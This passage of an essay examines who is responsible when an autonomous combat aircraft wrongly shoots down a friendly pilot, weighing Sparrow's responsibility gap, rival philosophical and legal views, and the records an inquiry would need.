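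Klein wanted a human involved in targeting decisions until autonomous systems had proved accurate. After that, he would have confined lethal autonomous missions to a "kill box", a defined block of space where a person clears each attack or can override it. The hypothetical F-16 case meets his requirement because the lead approved the shot. His rule ensures that investigators can name someone responsible, but that person may not have been able to prevent the death.

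### Sparrow's responsibility gap

If a weapon is autonomous enough, the answer to Klein's question may be nobody. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. It has not malfunctioned, and it has reasons for the attack, such as avoiding the need to guard prisoners.

1. A war is just only if someone can justly answer for the deaths in it.
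2. The programmers cannot, if they disclosed the weapon's limits, or if it learned to act in ways they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander cannot, because orders influence the weapon's choice of target but do not determine it.
4. The machine cannot, because only something that can suffer can be punished.
5. Nobody else is left, so using such weapons is wrong.

The requirement that someone answer for each death rests on respect for the people killed. Sparrow thinks an army that accepts no responsibility for killing its enemies treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that accidents sometimes leave nobody to blame, but objects to weapons that typically have this result, so the death of one F-16 pilot would not prove his conclusion.

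The claim about the commander is the most disputed. Sparrow accepts that a commander answers for an artillery shell that lands off target, because the commander took that risk by firing. He thinks this doesn't extend to a weapon that really chooses its own targets, which he compares to a child soldier, who is independent enough to escape adults' control but not mature enough to take the blame.

A CCA that needs approval for every shot does not yet decide to fire on its own. Sparrow agrees that human approval avoids the problem of who is responsible for now, but he expects the speed of combat to push people out of the decision. He also describes a pilot who relies on software to mark aircraft as friend or foe. The lead is in almost exactly the same position. Sparrow asks whether we can still hold that pilot responsible if the software is wrong, and leaves the question open.

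### A death without negligence

*Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) uses the comparison with child soldiers to argue against Sparrow. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group that began in Uganda, abducted children and made them fight. Simpson and Müller consider its leaders plainly responsible for the killings the children committed, however independently they acted. They argue that those who deploy a nearly autonomous weapon are likewise responsible for its unjust killings.

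This argument is persuasive when the people who deploy a weapon could have foreseen the harm. In a harder case, suppose the testers reported every weakness they could find, the commander required two independent sensors, and the lead spent 90 seconds checking and called the battle manager. But a failed transponder, a data-link fault and a rare radar reflection coincided, and the missile still killed the F-16's pilot.

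Simpson and Müller accept that nobody may be to blame for such a death. They compare it to the collapse of a sound bridge after rainfall expected once in 300 years. Engineers could have built a stronger bridge, but the money would have done more good elsewhere. A company that sells a useful drug with a rare, serious side effect may still owe its victims compensation, even if nobody is to blame for selling it. On this view, the air force would have to explain the pilot's death and perhaps compensate the family, but would have nobody to punish.

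They attach two conditions. The weapon must put civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as technology allows. We can apply the same test to friendly pilots. Suppose fighters alone shoot down one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties, and fighters with CCAs shoot down one per 50,000. Over 100,000 sorties, friendly losses would fall from five to two. If no feasible design would do better, those two losses need not be anyone's fault.

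A single loss cannot show whether the software meets that standard. Software that meets it still has an 18% chance of at least one loss in the first 10,000 sorties, and the chance rises to 63% if the true loss rate is five times as high. An early loss is a good reason to investigate the software, but it does not prove that anyone was negligent.

In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke divides responsibility among the ranks of the military chain of command. This suits the original case, where several people each made a mistake. It doesn't help in the careful version, because dividing responsibility among five blameless people doesn't make any of them blameworthy. Dividing responsibility can also give each person an excuse to blame the others.

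Extending command responsibility has a similar limit. The term is narrower in international criminal law than in everyday military use. It means that commanders are liable for crimes by subordinates if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. Software cannot commit a crime, so lawmakers would have to write a new rule, such as one making commanders answer for known faults in a weapon as they do for known misconduct by troops. That rule would cover a commander who ignored the testers' figure, but not one who had no warning.

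Lawmakers could make the commander liable regardless of fault. In *Future Unmanned Combat Air Vehicles (UCAV) And The Ethics Of Responsibility*, Sandner admits that holding people responsible for actions they did not order is unjust, but thinks no better option exists yet. It would be less unfair if a senior officer volunteered to accept this liability before the aircraft entered service. Even then, the officer should have to explain the death and correct its causes, but should not go to prison for it.

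Sparrow has therefore identified a real gap in blame, but his conclusion depends on how often that gap occurs. Armed forces already accept some deaths without a culprit. A Canadian inquiry found that no one individual was to blame for the death of a Canadian soldier by friendly fire during a night battle in Afghanistan in 2006, CTV News reported. The philosopher John Danaher even argues that such gaps can be desirable because they spare people the burden of tragic choices, according to *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). Being spared that burden may comfort a careful pilot, but an air force that got used to deaths without culprits would have less reason to look for preventable causes.

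### What war-crimes law does not cover

The law of war crimes applies more readily to a mistaken attack on civilians than to one on friendly forces. In *The Legal and Moral Challenges Facing the 21st Century Air Commander*, Myers imagines a British drone that destroys a rebel leader's vehicle and may also kill 15 civilians. The British authorities must decide whether to charge the controller, who did not assign the mission, the ground crew, who did not know where the aircraft would patrol, or the software engineer, who did not know it was in use.

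If the missile kills a friendly pilot instead, most war-crimes rules don't cover the victim. They mainly protect civilians, prisoners and others outside the fighting, and regulate how each side treats the other. The International Criminal Court ruled in 2017 that rape can be a war crime even when the victim belongs to the attacker's own force, but that case concerned deliberate abuse. The crime of attacking civilians also requires intent, and the lead honestly believed she was shooting at an enemy aircraft.

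Military discipline covers such cases better, because dereliction of duty does not require intent to kill friendly forces. It can apply to the lead, the battle manager, the commander and any testers in uniform, but usually not to civilian engineers at the software company. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that families generally cannot sue a military supplier if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier disclosed any dangers that it knew of and the government did not. A lawsuit over the F-16 might therefore depend on whether the developer told the Air Force about the extra false alarms.

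The state may also avoid paying compensation. International law treats a CCA's shot as an act of the state that operates the aircraft, whether a person or software chose the target. But NATO members have agreed to waive claims against one another when a service member dies on official duty. US courts would also generally not let an American pilot's family sue the US government for a death that arose from military service. Sandner wants explicit rules on state responsibility for autonomous aircraft, so that governments cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the software.

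Safety investigators look for causes, so they can examine a death even when nobody deserves punishment. In the US Air Force, they can promise witnesses confidentiality, and commanders may not use that testimony to punish them. This protection matters because people who expect charges have good reason to stay silent. Both Tarnak Farm pilots refused to testify before either board, and Schmidt gave the Canadians only limited written answers.

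### Does the person who approves the shot really decide?

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* uses Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who absorbs the blame for a wider system's failure, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The lead in the invented case could easily become one, because everyone can see that she approved the shot, while the testers' figure is deep in a report.

A pilot has real authority over a shot only with enough time to judge, a way to check the target's label, and the freedom to refuse. In September 2006, an American A-10 pilot in Afghanistan mistook a garbage fire among Canadian troops for his target. One soldier died and 36 were injured. A Canadian inquiry found that he had not verified the target with his targeting pod and head-up display, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. These gave him a second source of information that he did not use, so it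 was fair to treat the mistake as his.

The lead's responsibility depends on why she took only six seconds. If the contact was 80 kilometres away and threatened nobody, she could have waited and called the battle manager, and she shares the blame for not doing so. If she was trained to approve labels quickly, or had to answer several requests at once, her approval was closer to the nominal veto discussed earlier.

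Investigators could test whether other pilots would have approved the same shot by putting 20 pilots of similar experience in a simulator with the same display, workload and rules, without telling them that the contact was friendly. The simulation would also have to include ordinary enemy contacts, or the pilots would guess the test's purpose. If 19 approved the shot, punishing the lead would do little to prevent another wrong shot, and the commander who kept those working conditions in place should answer for them. If only four approved, the lead would be much more clearly at fault.

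### What an inquiry would need to recover

To run that simulation, investigators need a recording of what the lead saw, since the software may have calculated a warning that the screen did not show. They also need the sensor data used to assign the label, including raw radar returns and every attempt to get an IFF reply.

The Air Force must also keep a working copy of the exact software that flew, including its learned network, aircraft library and settings. Investigators can then feed the recorded data into that copy and change one thing at a time. If the version before the latest update labels the F-16 "unknown", the update is a likely cause.

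Records of orders should include the rules of engagement, the limits loaded before take-off, every transfer of authority, and each approval or order to hold fire. These records need precise times. At Tarnak Farm, the case against Schmidt depended on the order to hold fire coming before he dropped the bomb. If the clocks on the F-22 and the CCA differ by three seconds, investigators may be unable to tell whether an order to cancel came two seconds before launch or just after it.

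The inquiry should also see the requests that pilots refused and the shots they cancelled, because these help show how often the software is wrong. It needs the test reports and the developer's internal warnings to establish who knew about a weakness. The CCA may not survive the mission, so before it fires it should copy the most important data to another aircraft, if the link allows.

Even with complete records, investigators may not be able to give the pilot's family a satisfying explanation. They can rerun the software and show that the neural network's label changes when the F-16 turns 10 degrees, but the family may not see that as a reason for the shot. Investigators can still explain why the testers, the commander and the lead relied on the software.

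Neither the developer nor the squadron should control the only copy of the evidence. The two Tarnak Farm boards exchanged raw data but analysed it separately, and an air force and its software supplier could do the same under an independent investigator. Secrecy would still be a problem for a lead facing punishment over a CCA's mistake, who might need the software's secret error rates to show that she could not have caught it. In March 2004 an Air Force appeals court denied Schmidt's lawyers classified information they considered crucial to his defence.
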